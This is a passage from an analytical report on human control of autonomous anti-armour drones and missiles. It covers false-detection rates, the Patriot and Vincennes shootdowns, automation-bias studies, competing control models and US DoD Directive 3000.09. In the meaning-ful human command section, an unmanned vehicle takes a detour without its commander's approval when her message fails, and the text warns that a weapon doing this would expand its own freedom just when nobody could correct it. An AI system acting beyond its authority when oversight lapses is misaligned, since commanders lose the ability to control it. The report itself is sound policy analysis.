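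The chance of a false detection may also depend on the length of the search, because a loitering weapon may photograph the same car repeatedly. If each look independently carried the example's 2 percent chance of error, ten looks would give an 18 percent chance of at least one false detection. If the error depended entirely on the car's appearance, the chance would stay at 2 percent. The actual figure is probably between the two. For a long search, *f* must therefore be the chance of a mistake over the whole time a vehicle is in view, which a test on single images will usually understate.

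The formula also assumes that the software is equally likely to misidentify any vehicle. It ignores false detections of debris or buildings, which would increase with the area searched even if the area contained no vehicles. It counts every recognised tank as a correct detection, even if the tank belongs to the attacker's own side, its crew has surrendered, or it is parked against an occupied house. The share of attacks that should not happen is therefore higher than the share of wrong detections.

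### What this means for planning

A commander usually cannot improve the software on the day of the attack and may not know *f* to within a factor of ten. But the commander can limit where and how long the weapon searches, what it may attack and how many times. Halving *N* halves the average number of false detections whatever *f* is, so limits are useful even when nobody trusts the published error rates. The formula also quantifies the argument by Wood and colleagues that the context and limits of use usually matter more than the system itself, since *N* and *T* describe the place and only *d* and *f* describe the software.

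Limiting the **area** works best when somebody has recently located the tanks and can estimate the other traffic. This requires scouts or reconnaissance drones, which take time and can put soldiers in danger. A tight limit can also leave the weapon with nothing to attack if the tanks move half a kilometre. The limit's value also depends on how accurately the weapon can determine its own position. If jamming shifts a drone's estimate of its position by a kilometre, the area it searches shifts by the same distance.

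A limit on **duration** ends the search before the planner's information goes out of date. In the example, the tanks stayed where they were, and new traffic doubled the share of wrong detections in two hours. If three of the tanks had also driven away, 59 percent of the detections would have been wrong. A planner could let the weapon search for ten minutes, then require a fresh look at the area before anyone launches another.

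Restricting the **target type** lowers the chance of error if the permitted objects look different from everything else nearby. In Safdar and colleagues' test at 3 kilometres, the label "T-72" was right two and a half times as often as the label "pickup", and the researchers think the tank's size and heat may explain why it did best. A commander may want to add pickups to the list because armed groups often mount guns on them, but any pickup in the area could then be mistaken for a target. The commander could also require a higher score before the weapon attacks. If that reduced *f* to 0.5 percent and *d* to 60 percent, a quarter of the detections in the whole area would be wrong instead of nearly half, but the software would find only three of the five tanks.

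A limit on the **number of attacks** reduces the number of wrong attacks without making any single attack more accurate. With 47 percent of detections wrong, a weapon limited to two attacks would make about one wrong attack on average, compared with four without the limit. The limit is most useful against shared errors. On the foggy day in the example, it would allow at most two attacks on the 40 false detections. Planners also have to count attacks across weapons, because twenty drones with one warhead each can make twenty attacks.

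Bode and Watts recommend a treaty that controls the area, duration and surroundings in which loitering munitions and similar weapons are used, and restricts their targets to objects that are military by nature. They also want to prohibit machine learning in the targeting functions of loitering munitions because it makes individual decisions harder to predict and explain. This would exclude most of the camera software described above. The fall from 99.6 to 69.9 percent over an extra half-kilometre supports their worry about unpredictability. But older methods that match stored patterns also make mistakes, and banning machine learning would not stop anyone from sending a simpler weapon to search a busy district for hours.

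Limits set before launch give a person real control over how many wrong attacks to expect, but no control over an individual attack. The person who draws a box on a map decides which vehicles are exposed to the weapon's mistakes and for how long, and in the example this made more difference than an inattentive reviewer did. However, that person has not looked at any particular vehicle and cannot respond to what happens inside the box after the link fails, which is a fair objection to calling these limits human control at all.

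### Four weapons compared

The importance of the limits set before launch depends on how late a person can still intervene. The table compares four kinds of anti-armour weapon.

| Weapon | Who picks the vehicle | When | How late a person can stop the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guided missile (wire or laser) | The operator, who can see it | Before launch | Shortly before impact, by steering the missile away |
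| Sensor-fuzed munition | The munition, from whatever is below it | Seconds before it fires | Before the gunner fires the shell or the aircrew release the bomb |
| Recallable loitering munition | The operator, on video | While the weapon circles | Two seconds before impact for the SkyStriker, according to the catalogue by Watts and Bode, if the link holds |
| Self-selecting drone | The software, within limits people set | At any point in the search, possibly hours after launch | Before launch if the drone has no link; otherwise shortly before impact, if somebody is watching |

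TechRadar's *This NATO-backed drone AI picked its own target and struck it* describes a January 2026 test in Sweden. A small drone flew over a snow-covered range and found several objects. Its software ranked an armoured engineering vehicle as the most valuable, and the drone dropped an explosive on it. People had set the limits of the mission and pressed a button to start it. A pilot with a continuous connection could have stopped the attack but did not step in. Without that connection, the drone could have made the same choice and nobody could have intervened, so a self-selecting drone needs two answers in the last column. One successful attack on a test range also does not show how often the software would pick the wrong vehicle among hundreds on public roads.

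Nobody can stop a sensor-fuzed munition, or a drone without a communications link, after launch. The munition's fall limits the area and time of its search, but a person has to set those limits for the drone, and someone else can later widen them by changing the settings.

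## What the human decides and what can be known in time

An operator who approves an attack makes a real decision only if they had some chance of finding a reason to refuse. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) quote John Hawley, a US Army psychologist who worked for years on the Patriot air defence system, as observing that an army can meet a requirement for human control with little more than "a warm body at the system's control station". The study covers 28 air defence systems. Software has classified targets for such systems for decades, so they offer some of the best evidence on how human judgement changes when a machine proposes the target.

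Bode and Watts conclude that operators must understand the situation around them, how the system chooses targets, and where it goes wrong, and must be able to question its output and stop the attack. Someone attacking a tank therefore needs a usable picture of the situation, knowledge of the weapon's limits, enough time, and the power to refuse.

### How the operator's position gets worse

To be usable, the video must show the tank's surroundings as well as the tank. Small details disappear first when the video degrades, so the operator may still recognise a tank but not the people beside it.

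An operator who knows the weapon's limits can judge when to doubt it. If she knows that the software confuses excavators with tanks at long range, she will wait until the drone is closer. When the link is poor, she may be unable to tell whether a rectangle on her screen has stopped moving because the vehicle has stopped, the software has lost it or the video has frozen. If she handles several models of drone, she has to remember the weaknesses of each.

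Time is easier to quantify. Suppose, using invented figures, that each drone proposes a vehicle as a target every five minutes on average and a proper check takes 40 seconds.

| Drones per operator | Average time available per vehicle | Share of the operator's time that proper checks would take |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 seconds | 13% |
| 5 | 60 seconds | 67% |
| 10 | 30 seconds | 133% |
| 20 | 15 seconds | 267% |

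An operator with ten drones cannot check every vehicle properly. Even with five, if the proposals come at random, there is about a 40 percent chance that another drone proposes a target while she is still checking one. She can then either hurry or let the second drone wait, which uses up its battery. If two drones are on their final approach at once, she can watch for a passing car in only one of the attacks.

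An operator's power to refuse an attack depends on her unit as well as on the link and the weapon's cut-off. If her commander questions her whenever she refuses an attack but never when she approves one, she will soon refuse less often. When many drones are in the air, each refusal also takes time that she needs for the next decision.

Having little to do can be just as harmful. According to Bode and Watts, people who monitor an automated system tend to have either too much work or too little, and those with too little stop paying attention. They report that this inattention contributed to the Patriot accidents. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) lists the growing number of robots per person among the changes that make military work with robots harder, but does not measure its effect. The table therefore shows only when careful checking becomes impossible,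 and operators may well become careless long before that.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles from the ground. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its software classifies each one and displays it to the crew as a symbol. In semi-automatic mode, the crew decides whether to fire. In automatic mode, the system can fire by itself once the crew has set it to "ready", and the crew has only a few seconds to veto a shot.

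During the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March 2003. The junior defence minister Ivor Caplin (2004) told Parliament that the battery had mistaken the aircraft for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and had fired in self-defence. The Tornado's identification equipment, which should have answered the battery's electronic query, had failed. A Patriot then locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot responded by attacking the battery. On 2 April Patriots shot down a US Navy F-18. Three aircrew died in the two shootdowns.

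Bode and Watts write that US forces used the Patriot in automatic mode in this war. But the British Ministry of Defence, in its summary of the inquiry into the Tornado shootdown, says the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to engage. A human could therefore have prevented the shootdown.

The crew had poor information. They saw a symbol that met the criteria for a missile and got no reply to their query. The inquiry found that the criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general and should have been much narrower, based on the known threat from Iraq. According to Bode and Watts, the US Army already knew that the software sometimes misclassified objects, but it kept promising a technical fix instead of warning the operators. The minute the crew had was nearly enough time to avoid the mistake. The inquiry concluded that if they had held their fire, the system would probably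 have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

The crew could have refused to fire, but their training discouraged it. The Ministry of Defence states that Patriot crews learned "to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". It also describes this crew as fully trained, whereas Bode and Watts stress that a 22-year-old lieutenant fresh out of training made the decision. Both descriptions can be true, and if so, more training of the same kind would not have helped, because that training taught crews to trust the system.

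Fox News reported that the Patriots also appeared to have shot down nine Iraqi missiles. On that count, two of their 11 engagements, or 18 percent, hit friendly aircraft. The risk to a friendly pilot was much lower than that, because the batteries did not fire at most of the aircraft they could detect. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, investigated the incidents. According to SpaceNews, it found that the Patriots had too much autonomy and that their operators should have played a greater part in choosing targets. The panel still called the Patriot's performance a substantial success.

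The army then required Patriot crews to get specific authorisation from the air force before firing. Bode and Watts quote Hawley's complaint that this "took Patriot out of the fight", because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for such a check. They argue more broadly that states have come to accept a minor role for the human without ever openly deciding to. The new rule is some evidence against this, since the army tightened control even though doing so made Patriot less effective, but it did so only after three deaths.

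### Too little trust in the machine

People can also go wrong by disregarding accurate information. In July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's combat system, Aegis, showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew told the captain it was descending towards them. Aegis had given the aircraft a new track number without the captain's knowledge and reassigned the old number to a navy jet that was coming in to land. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner first appeared on radar. A nearby frigate, USS *Sides*, had the same radar data but no Aegis. Its captain held his fire because the aircraft was not behaving like a combat aircraft.

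Some analysts describe this as under-trust, the opposite of automation bias. Bode and Watts consider that label too simple and blame the difficulty of working with such a complex system under stress. In either case, telling operators to distrust the machine more would not have saved the airliner. They needed to know when its information was good, and somebody needed to check the display again.

Bode and Watts selected cases in which the system and its operators failed. Their study can show how human control breaks down but not how often, because nobody has counted the times an operator noticed an error and held fire. These accidents therefore do not show that human review is usually worthless.

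### Experiments on automation bias

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft-identification task. Some received advice from what the researchers described as an AI, and others from a human analyst. The researchers presented the adviser as either highly competent or less so.

In the experiment, people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. Those who knew a little showed automation bias, which levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser also affected how people responded. A short introduction to a system could therefore make its users worse at checking it, if it gives them confidence before they learn where the system fails. This is a worrying possibility for drone crews, since some Ukrainian soldiers learn to use drones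 with automated functions in a day or less. But the experiment did not test weapons training, and general knowledge of AI differs from knowledge of one weapon.

Soldiers may not behave like the general public, so *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compares cadets at the US Military Academy with civilians. Each participant classifies ten aircraft as their own country's or an adversary's, using the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. The adviser is either an AI or a human analyst, has either "undergone extensive testing and training" or is still in testing, and gives either accurate or inaccurate advice. These combinations make eight groups, and a ninth is the control. The inaccurate advice matters most because people who accept accurate advice may have checked it or simply agreed, and only inaccurate advice shows which they did.

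Even a large difference between cadets and civilians would leave much unknown about drone crews. The participants know which three features to look for, and those features determine the correct answer. An operator looking at a blurred vehicle may not know which features matter, and must still decide whether to attack after identifying it.

### How far this applies to attacks on armour

A drone operator attacking a tank should have an easier decision, in most respects, than an air defence crew. The Patriot crew believed a missile was coming at them, so waiting could have killed them. A drone operator several kilometres away usually risks losing a drone or letting the tank escape if she hesitates. She also sees video rather than a symbol, and can often ask for another look. But if the tank is shelling soldiers nearby, people may die while she waits, and her position is closer to that of the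 Patriot crew.

In other ways her task is harder. Most military aircraft and airliners carry equipment that can identify them to a radar, although it failed on the Tornado. Tractors and buses have no such equipment. In wartime, roads also have far more civilian traffic close to military targets than most airspace does. A small drone's video also tends to get worse as it approaches its target.

The specific numbers therefore do not carry over, and there is no reason to expect 18 percent of drone attacks to hit the wrong vehicle because 18 percent of Patriot engagements hit the wrong target. The way people come to trust a machine probably does carry over, since it depends on training, workload and experience of the machine being right, all of which drone units have. The experiments show that such trust can affect judgement even without danger or fatigue, and the accidents show that it can also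 do so when lives are at stake. Neither establishes how often it affects attacks on armour, but an army could find out fairly cheaply by adding known false targets to its operators' training and counting how many they approve.

### A person chooses the target

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini propose a strict default with negotiated exceptions. By default, a human selects the target, either alone or from several that a program suggests. States must agree on an exception for a specific weapon and use before a program may select the target and a human merely approve it. They must also agree before a human may merely supervise with a veto, which Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept only for defences against objects such as incoming shells. Anything the states have not agreed to remains forbidden, so the rule would also cover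 new kinds of weapon that nobody had foreseen.

The best argument from advocates of human control is that machines and people make different mistakes. Testers have tricked image-recognition software into identifying a school bus as an ostrich, a mistake no operator would make. So a person could catch some of a weapon's errors even if it made fewer than soldiers do overall. Advocates also want a human involved so that someone is accountable for the attack, and because they think only a moral agent should decide whether people live or die.

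The exceptions depend on the weapon's task, its surroundings and how it works. In a desert or on the high seas, where there are no civilians, it might be enough for a person to approve the machine's choice, since that person could still check whether anyone has surrendered. A salvo of missiles sent to destroy a specific line of tanks needs no exception, even if the missiles divide the tanks among themselves, because a human has chosen the line. Amoroso and Tamburrini would not allow an exception for a Brimstone that searches a box on a map, though they call it a borderline case.

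Critics can fairly object that this makes the weapon depend on a link or on an operator who has already seen the target. Hepworth and colleagues find it paradoxical to field autonomous machines and then restrict their autonomy to meet a requirement for control. Operators may also approve attacks without properly judging them. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge this danger and would require weapons to explain their proposals in terms operators can understand, and armies to teach operators where the weapons fail. They add that automation bias gets worse when a person can only override choices the machine has already made, which is why they rank the veto so low on their scale.

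### A person sets the limits beforehand

The Dutch government has argued that commanders can exercise meaningful control while planning an attack, an approach known as the "wider loop". This approach has several advantages. A planner may have hours rather than seconds, and can compare several sources, consult a lawyer and move the attack to a time when the road is empty. Jamming cannot interrupt a decision that has already been made. In the worked example of false detections, searching only the area where scouts had found the tanks prevented more wrong attacks than an inattentive reviewer did.

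Two philosophers whom Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss make the idea more precise. Susanne Burri argues that the worry about unlawful attacks disappears if a conscientious commander uses the weapon only where it can recognise conditions that are sufficient to justify lethal force. Johannes Himmelreich defines the control a commander needs. She controls whether an outcome occurs if there is an order she can give such that:

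- if she gives it, the outcome occurs in all relevantly similar situations
- if she does not give it, the outcome does not occur in those situations

The outcome a commander controls can be a probability. If she sends a drone down a road, she may have no control, in this sense, over whether it hits a particular bus, but she may control whether the people on that road face a 1 percent risk or none. This seems the right way to describe what limits achieve, and it shows that she has to know before launch how large the risk is.

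Amoroso and Tamburrini criticize the phrase "relevantly similar". The commander has to be confident that the real road will resemble the one she planned for, and her confidence should fall as the battle becomes more confused. They accept limits on area and time alone only if these are so narrow that the choice of target can be reliably traced back to a human. They give no figure for how narrow the limits must be, and different armies would probably set very different ones.

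### Meaningful human command

Hepworth and colleagues start from the way armies already manage people. In mission command, which most Western armies say they follow, a commander states an operation's purpose, the result she wants and the risks she will accept. Her subordinates decide how to achieve that result. A platoon leader who loses radio contact keeps making decisions, and people still regard him as under the army's control. Meaningful human command would extend this relationship to machines, which would act within the commander's intent after testing, certification and joint training.

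Its main attraction is that it is designed to work when communication links are broken. It also places responsibility with someone who has authority over the whole operation, rather than with an operator who had seconds to press a button. Hepworth and colleagues argue that the use of such a machine always results from a chain of human decisions, so there is always a chain of responsibility.

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate the idea with a fictional story about an unmanned vehicle carrying a wounded soldier to surgery. The commander orders it to put concealment before speed and to consult her if a change of route would add more than 5 percent to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 percent. The vehicle tries to consult her, but its message fails to get through, so it takes the detour. She approves this afterwards. They present the outcome as mission command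 working as it should.

That may be right for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon, because the machine would expand its own freedom to act just when nobody could correct it. The comparison with a platoon leader is also weaker than it looks, because he understands without instructions that a bus full of passengers changes the decision, whereas a drone reacts only to what its developers have designed it to detect. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust, one of the foundations of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they do not claim that anyone can predict a machine's behaviour in every circumstance.

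### A lost link and a bus on the road

An operator sends a drone against a column of tanks on a country road. The link fails two minutes before impact, when the drone, flying at 100 kilometres an hour, is still 3.3 kilometres away. A bus then turns on to the road. A bus travelling at 50 kilometres an hour covers about 1.7 kilometres in two minutes, so it was probably not in the picture when the operator last saw the road, and she had no reason to call off the attack, however carefully she looked.

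If she had not yet selected a tank, the default proposed by Amoroso and Tamburrini forbids the drone from continuing. She probably had not, because the longest lock range that CSIS reports from Ukraine is two kilometres. If she had selected one, Amoroso and Tamburrini's scheme is less satisfactory. They place weapons that lock on to a preselected target at the highest level of human control, but they also want a human to be able to prevent a disaster, and for two minutes no one can. A missile that arrives five seconds after launch raises the same problem, but much less can change in that time. Their scale needs a limit on the time between a human's last look and the impact.

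Limits set beforehand can supply it. The planner could order the drone to break off and come down in an empty field if the link fails more than ten seconds before impact. In ten seconds the bus covers only about 140 metres, so any bus that could reach the tanks would probably have been visible before the link failed. The bus in this case would be safe. But the enemy could then defeat many attacks by jamming the drone early, which is what target lock is meant to prevent. The planner could reasonably allow a longer interval on a road that soldiers have closed to traffic, but two minutes is far too long on a bus route in the morning.

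Under meaningful human command, the result depends on the orders. If the orders are in effect to destroy the column, and the drone treats a lost link as permission to act on its own initiative, it will continue the attack. An order to spare civilians helps only if the drone can recognise a bus in time, and current detectors perform poorly on small objects seen from the air. Human subordinates do not always hold back when they lose contact with command either. In January 2020, an Iranian air defence crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran. According to the Iranian account cited by Bode and Watts, the operator tried to get authorisation but could not get through, had about ten seconds to decide, and fired.

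The commander could instead order that the machine have less authority when it loses contact. Kate Devitt, who introduced the term "meaningful human command" in 2023, proposed something close to this. Her "advanced control directives", based on the instructions patients leave in case they can no longer speak for themselves, set out in advance what a machine may do in a range of situations. Such a directive keeps the bus safe, but for the same reason the planner's limit does, which is that a person decided before launch what the drone should do if it lost contact.

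The commander has to decide whether to lose some drones to jamming or accept some risk to whoever comes down the road, and she has time to think about it. Every order to launch such a drone should have to include that decision. It does not replace having someone who can see a particular tank choose it as the target, which is still the best protection against attacking the wrong vehicle.

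## National rules on human judgement

A commander who decides what a drone should do when its link fails must follow national rules. In the United States, the main one is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*.

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to revise the directive and required it to review the text every year. The Pentagon appears not to have published a revision, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version. The memorandum also requires a classified annex, so some of the new guidance may stay secret.

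### What the directive requires

The directive uses the standard definition of an autonomous weapon, one that selects and attacks targets by itself once activated. It counts such a weapon as autonomous rather than semi-autonomous even if an operator watches it and can override it.

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not require a human to approve each strike, though people often read it that way. It sets out a procedure for approving weapons that select their own targets, so it does not ban them. When the department released the 2023 version, an official told Breaking Defense that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system". In a 2018 paper for the CCW expert group, the US government had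 interpreted human judgement as concerning how, when, where and why people use a weapon, and as not requiring manual control of it.

A commander who sends a self-selecting drone into a small area where scouts have just found tanks could therefore satisfy the rule without seeing any of the vehicles it attacks. The directive requires the weapon to finish its attacks within a time and an area that match what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get operator input before continuing. The 2012 version mentioned only time. Adding area is an improvement because the area largely determines how many civilian vehicles the software could misidentify, but the directive sets no maximum size for it.

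The directive excludes mines, unguided munitions, unexploded ordnance, cyber capabilities and munitions that an operator guides by hand. The last group probably includes ordinary FPV drones, which a pilot steers until impact. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms and anything else that is not a weapon system, which is a more important gap for attacks on armour. An unarmed drone may find a vehicle and label it a tank, and a crew several kilometres away may fire at the vehicle because of that label. The directive covers the crew's weapon if it has autonomous or semi-autonomous functions, but it does not cover the drone.

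CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* proposes to close this gap by treating the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as one weapon system. That system would include the software that identifies the target, but it might also include many maps, databases and radios, so someone would have to decide which components count as part of the weapon.

### Who must approve an autonomous weapon

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the forces receive them for use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

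| Subject | What they verify before development | What they verify before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | The design allows it | Demonstrations of the weapon, training and procedures have shown that they allow it |
| Failures | The design makes them less likely and less harmful | Safeguards are in place, and someone will monitor changes in use and surroundings |
| Testing | Plans for realistic tests exist | Tests have assessed performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action |
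| Law | Lawyers have completed a preliminary review | Lawyers have completed the full review |

Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review, as are weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as jammers, and certain supervised defensive weapons. The defensive exemption is for weapons that strike "materiel" (equipment, not people) to protect crewed bases, vehicles and ships against sudden or massed attacks, or to protect unmanned vehicles in the field. A tank is equipment even with a crew inside. Read literally, the exemption could therefore cover a supervised weapon that selects and attacks tanks storming a base, but not one sent to find and attack them beyond the front.

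The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The 2012 version of the directive expressly excluded the legal review from this waiver, but the 2023 version drops that exception. A separate paragraph still requires the armed services to conduct a legal review of every autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon, so a waiver very probably does not remove that duty, though the 2012 wording was clearer.

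### What testing must show

Testers must establish that a weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, and must look for unforeseen behaviour. If the weapon contains AI, they must also confirm that its developers can retrain it quickly on new data. The 2012 version said these measures would "ensure" that weapons worked as expected, whereas the 2023 version requires "sufficient confidence". The newer wording is more realistic about what tests can achieve, but someone must still decide how much confidence is sufficient.

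The directive sets no maximum rate of false detections. It defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks "to acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives", and has the under secretary for research oversee the setting of minimum standards. A single figure for all weapons would make little sense, because the share of detections that are wrong also depends on the traffic where the weapon is used. A test report could still state what kind of place its results apply to and how many different civilian vehicles the testers used, but the directive does not require either.

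The directive says weapons must be consistent with the Pentagon's wider guidance on AI, and there is some evidence of how closely the department's projects follow that guidance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The auditors questioned officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach the principles had filled three of its ten posts by February.

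Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few to give a reliable rate, and some were at an early stage. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, which the department set out in a memo rather than in binding rules. But the directive itself requires monitoring of weapons, so if any of the three unsure officials was building a weapon, that official was unsure about an obligation. KJZZ does not say which projects the three worked on.

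### Three weapons under the directive

| Weapon | Class | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Missile that locks on after launch | Semi-autonomous if the crew has selected the tanks and plans the launch so that the seeker should find only them; otherwise autonomous | Only if autonomous |
| Drone with target lock | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Drone that picks its own vehicle | Autonomous | Yes, before development and before fielding |

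The drone with target lock is the easiest to classify. It is semi-autonomous, because a semi-autonomous weapon may steer itself towards a target that an operator has selected, and it remains so if it loses the radio link after the lock. But if the drone loses sight of the tank behind a barn and then locks on to a similar vehicle on the other side, the software may have selected a new target.

The 2012 version required semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms to be designed so that, if communications failed, they would attack only targets an authorised person had already selected. The 2023 version omits this rule. A drone designed to choose a new target after losing its link still counts as autonomous and needs senior review. But the old rule also obliged designers to consider what a drone might do unintentionally when its link failed, and now they have only the general duty to minimise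 failures.

A drone that picks its own vehicle needs both reviews even if it also has a mode in which the operator picks. The requirement is less clear for a drone whose software could select targets but has that function switched off, as Helsing says of the HX-2s it supplies to Ukraine. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons that have no mode in which they are "intended to function" autonomously. A disabled function is arguably not an intended mode, so such a drone could reach American forces without senior review. Switching the function on would be a modification that requires senior review, so the safeguard for these drones is a rule against enabling it without approval. The full text, which AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) reproduces, also forbids senior field commanders to use or modify a weapon in this way without specific approval.

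### Missiles that find the target after launch

The missile is harder to classify because its category depends on how people use it. Its seeker switches on in flight and homes in on what it finds, so no person has pointed it at a particular vehicle through a sight. Under the directive, such missiles still count as semi-autonomous if the crew relies on procedures "to maximize the probability" that, when the seeker switches on, the only targets in its "acquisition basket" (the area in which it can find a target) are those an operator selected.

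The clause makes sense because a crew that fires a missile at a column of tanks it has identified has chosen that column about as surely as a gunner who shells it, even if the missile arrives a minute later. Without the clause, many homing missiles that armed forces have used for decades would need senior approval. The clause would not cover the same missile fired into a valley where there might be tanks, because nobody would have selected a particular vehicle or group.

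A crew can maximise the probability that only the selected tanks are in the seeker's view and still leave it low. Suppose, with invented figures, that the view contains an average of 0.1 other vehicles on a quiet road and one on a busier road. If traffic is random, the chance that something besides the selected tanks is in view is about 10 percent on the quiet road and 63 percent on the busier one. If the crew had done everything it could on both roads, both missiles would count as semi-autonomous under the directive.

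The word "targets" is also ambiguous. If it means things an operator might want to attack, then six selected tanks and a bus satisfy the clause, because the bus is not a target. If it means anything the seeker might attack, the bus is also a target whenever the seeker could mistake it for a tank. The second reading fits the directive's stated aim of avoiding unintended attacks much better, but the text allows either.

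The department could fix both problems by setting a minimum probability that the seeker will find nothing else it might attack and a maximum age for the crew's last observation. The acquisition rules currently require officials only to document why a weapon does not need senior review. The working group that supports the reviewers advises on classification when a service asks, so a service confident that its missile is semi-autonomous need not ask.

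### Whether the standard is too vague

Human Rights Watch criticised the 2023 version for keeping the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" instead of requiring meaningful human control. In July 2026 Noah Tan argued in Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that "autonomous weapons" has no settled meaning. He says people routinely confuse semi-autonomous, operator-supervised and lethal autonomous weapons, which could lead to dangerous oversights when forces deploy them. He wants the pending update to tighten the definitions but not to introduce a new system.

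Tan's complaint is partly about the people who use the terms, since the directive does define "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised". The complaint applies better to the clause on homing missiles, because two crews could follow the definition there and still reach different answers about the same launch.

The United States replied in the same 2018 paper that "appropriate" has to be flexible because no fixed level of human judgement suits every weapon and setting. This is a strong argument against any single rule. A requirement that a person approve each target in the last ten seconds might protect a village from a drone, but it would disable a ship's defences against incoming missiles. It would add little in a desert where the only vehicles are the tanks a scout is watching.

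A flexible standard gets its meaning from decisions in particular cases. Courts have made "reasonable care" fairly definite by publishing judgments that later courts and drivers can follow. The Pentagon does not publish its decisions on weapons. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a spokesperson says the department cannot comment on the review of any particular weapon. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) still describes the department as largely unforthcoming. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether reviewers have ever rejected a weapon for allowing too little human judgement, and this is a more serious weakness than the word "appropriate". The department could publish summaries that leave out technical details.

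### Pressure on the American rules

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for weapons that are "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", but also for removing unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator, asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops, and questioned whether 90 days allowed enough analysis. He also warned that an enemy might provoke such an attack by manipulating hastily fielded weapons.

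The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can prevent the use of an AI system on which the forces depend, or materially modify it without the government's approval. Soldiers have good reason to want this, since a supplier could otherwise switch off a weapon during a battle. But it would also make a manufacturer's refusal to enable autonomous targeting, such as Helsing's, a weak safeguard in American service. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports a related dispute from early 2026, in which the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic after it rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons.

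Some members of Congress want to require human control by law, which an administration could not change by reissuing a directive. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, report that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to the annual defence bill to ensure that humans retain authority over lethal force. "Authority" could mean approving every strike or only approving the mission, so the provision would raise much the same question of interpretation as the directive.

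### Britain, France, Ukraine and Russia

**Britain** published its policy in 2022. It opposes weapons that would operate without meaningful, "context-appropriate" human involvement throughout their life, but does not require live supervision in every case. People can also exercise control by setting the limits within which a weapon operates. The policy is close to the American one, and a drone that selects which tank to attack within a tightly limited area could comply. In practice, British forces have sometimes been stricter, for example by marking individual targets for Brimstone missiles with a laser.

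In **France**, the Defence Ethics Committee, which advises the armed forces minister, said in 2021 that the country should renounce fully autonomous lethal weapons. It described these as able to change their own rules of operation beyond a set framework and to act without any assessment of the situation by human command. The committee would allow partly autonomous weapons under conditions that include human command and limits on the mission. A drone that searches a fixed area for a fixed list of vehicles does not rewrite its own rules, so it would probably count as partly autonomous in France, although it is autonomous under the American directive. What a country means by rejecting "fully autonomous weapons" therefore depends on how it defines them.

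**Ukraine** sets out its position mainly in official statements. The defence ministry's rule that a human makes the final choice of target is stricter than anything in the American directive. If the former minister's claim about the drone in Crimea is true, either the rule has exceptions or the ministry is only describing its usual practice.

**Russia** has told the CCW expert group that humans should keep control over weapons, but that each state should decide how. In a 2019 paper it described lethal autonomous weapons as unmanned technical means "other than ordnance", a term that includes munitions, that carry out missions without any operator involvement. If Russia regards a drone that destroys itself on impact as a munition, the V2U would fall outside this definition even if its software selects every target. Russian forces could then use such drones without contradicting their government's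 stated policy.

None of the other four countries has published a procedure as detailed as the American one, which names officials and requires two approvals. The comparison makes the United States look somewhat better than it should, because nobody outside the Pentagon can check how the procedure works. It also shows little about the weapons in use, since Ukraine and Russia, which have the most experience of launching small drones at tanks, have the least detailed policies of the five.

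### The legal review of new weapons

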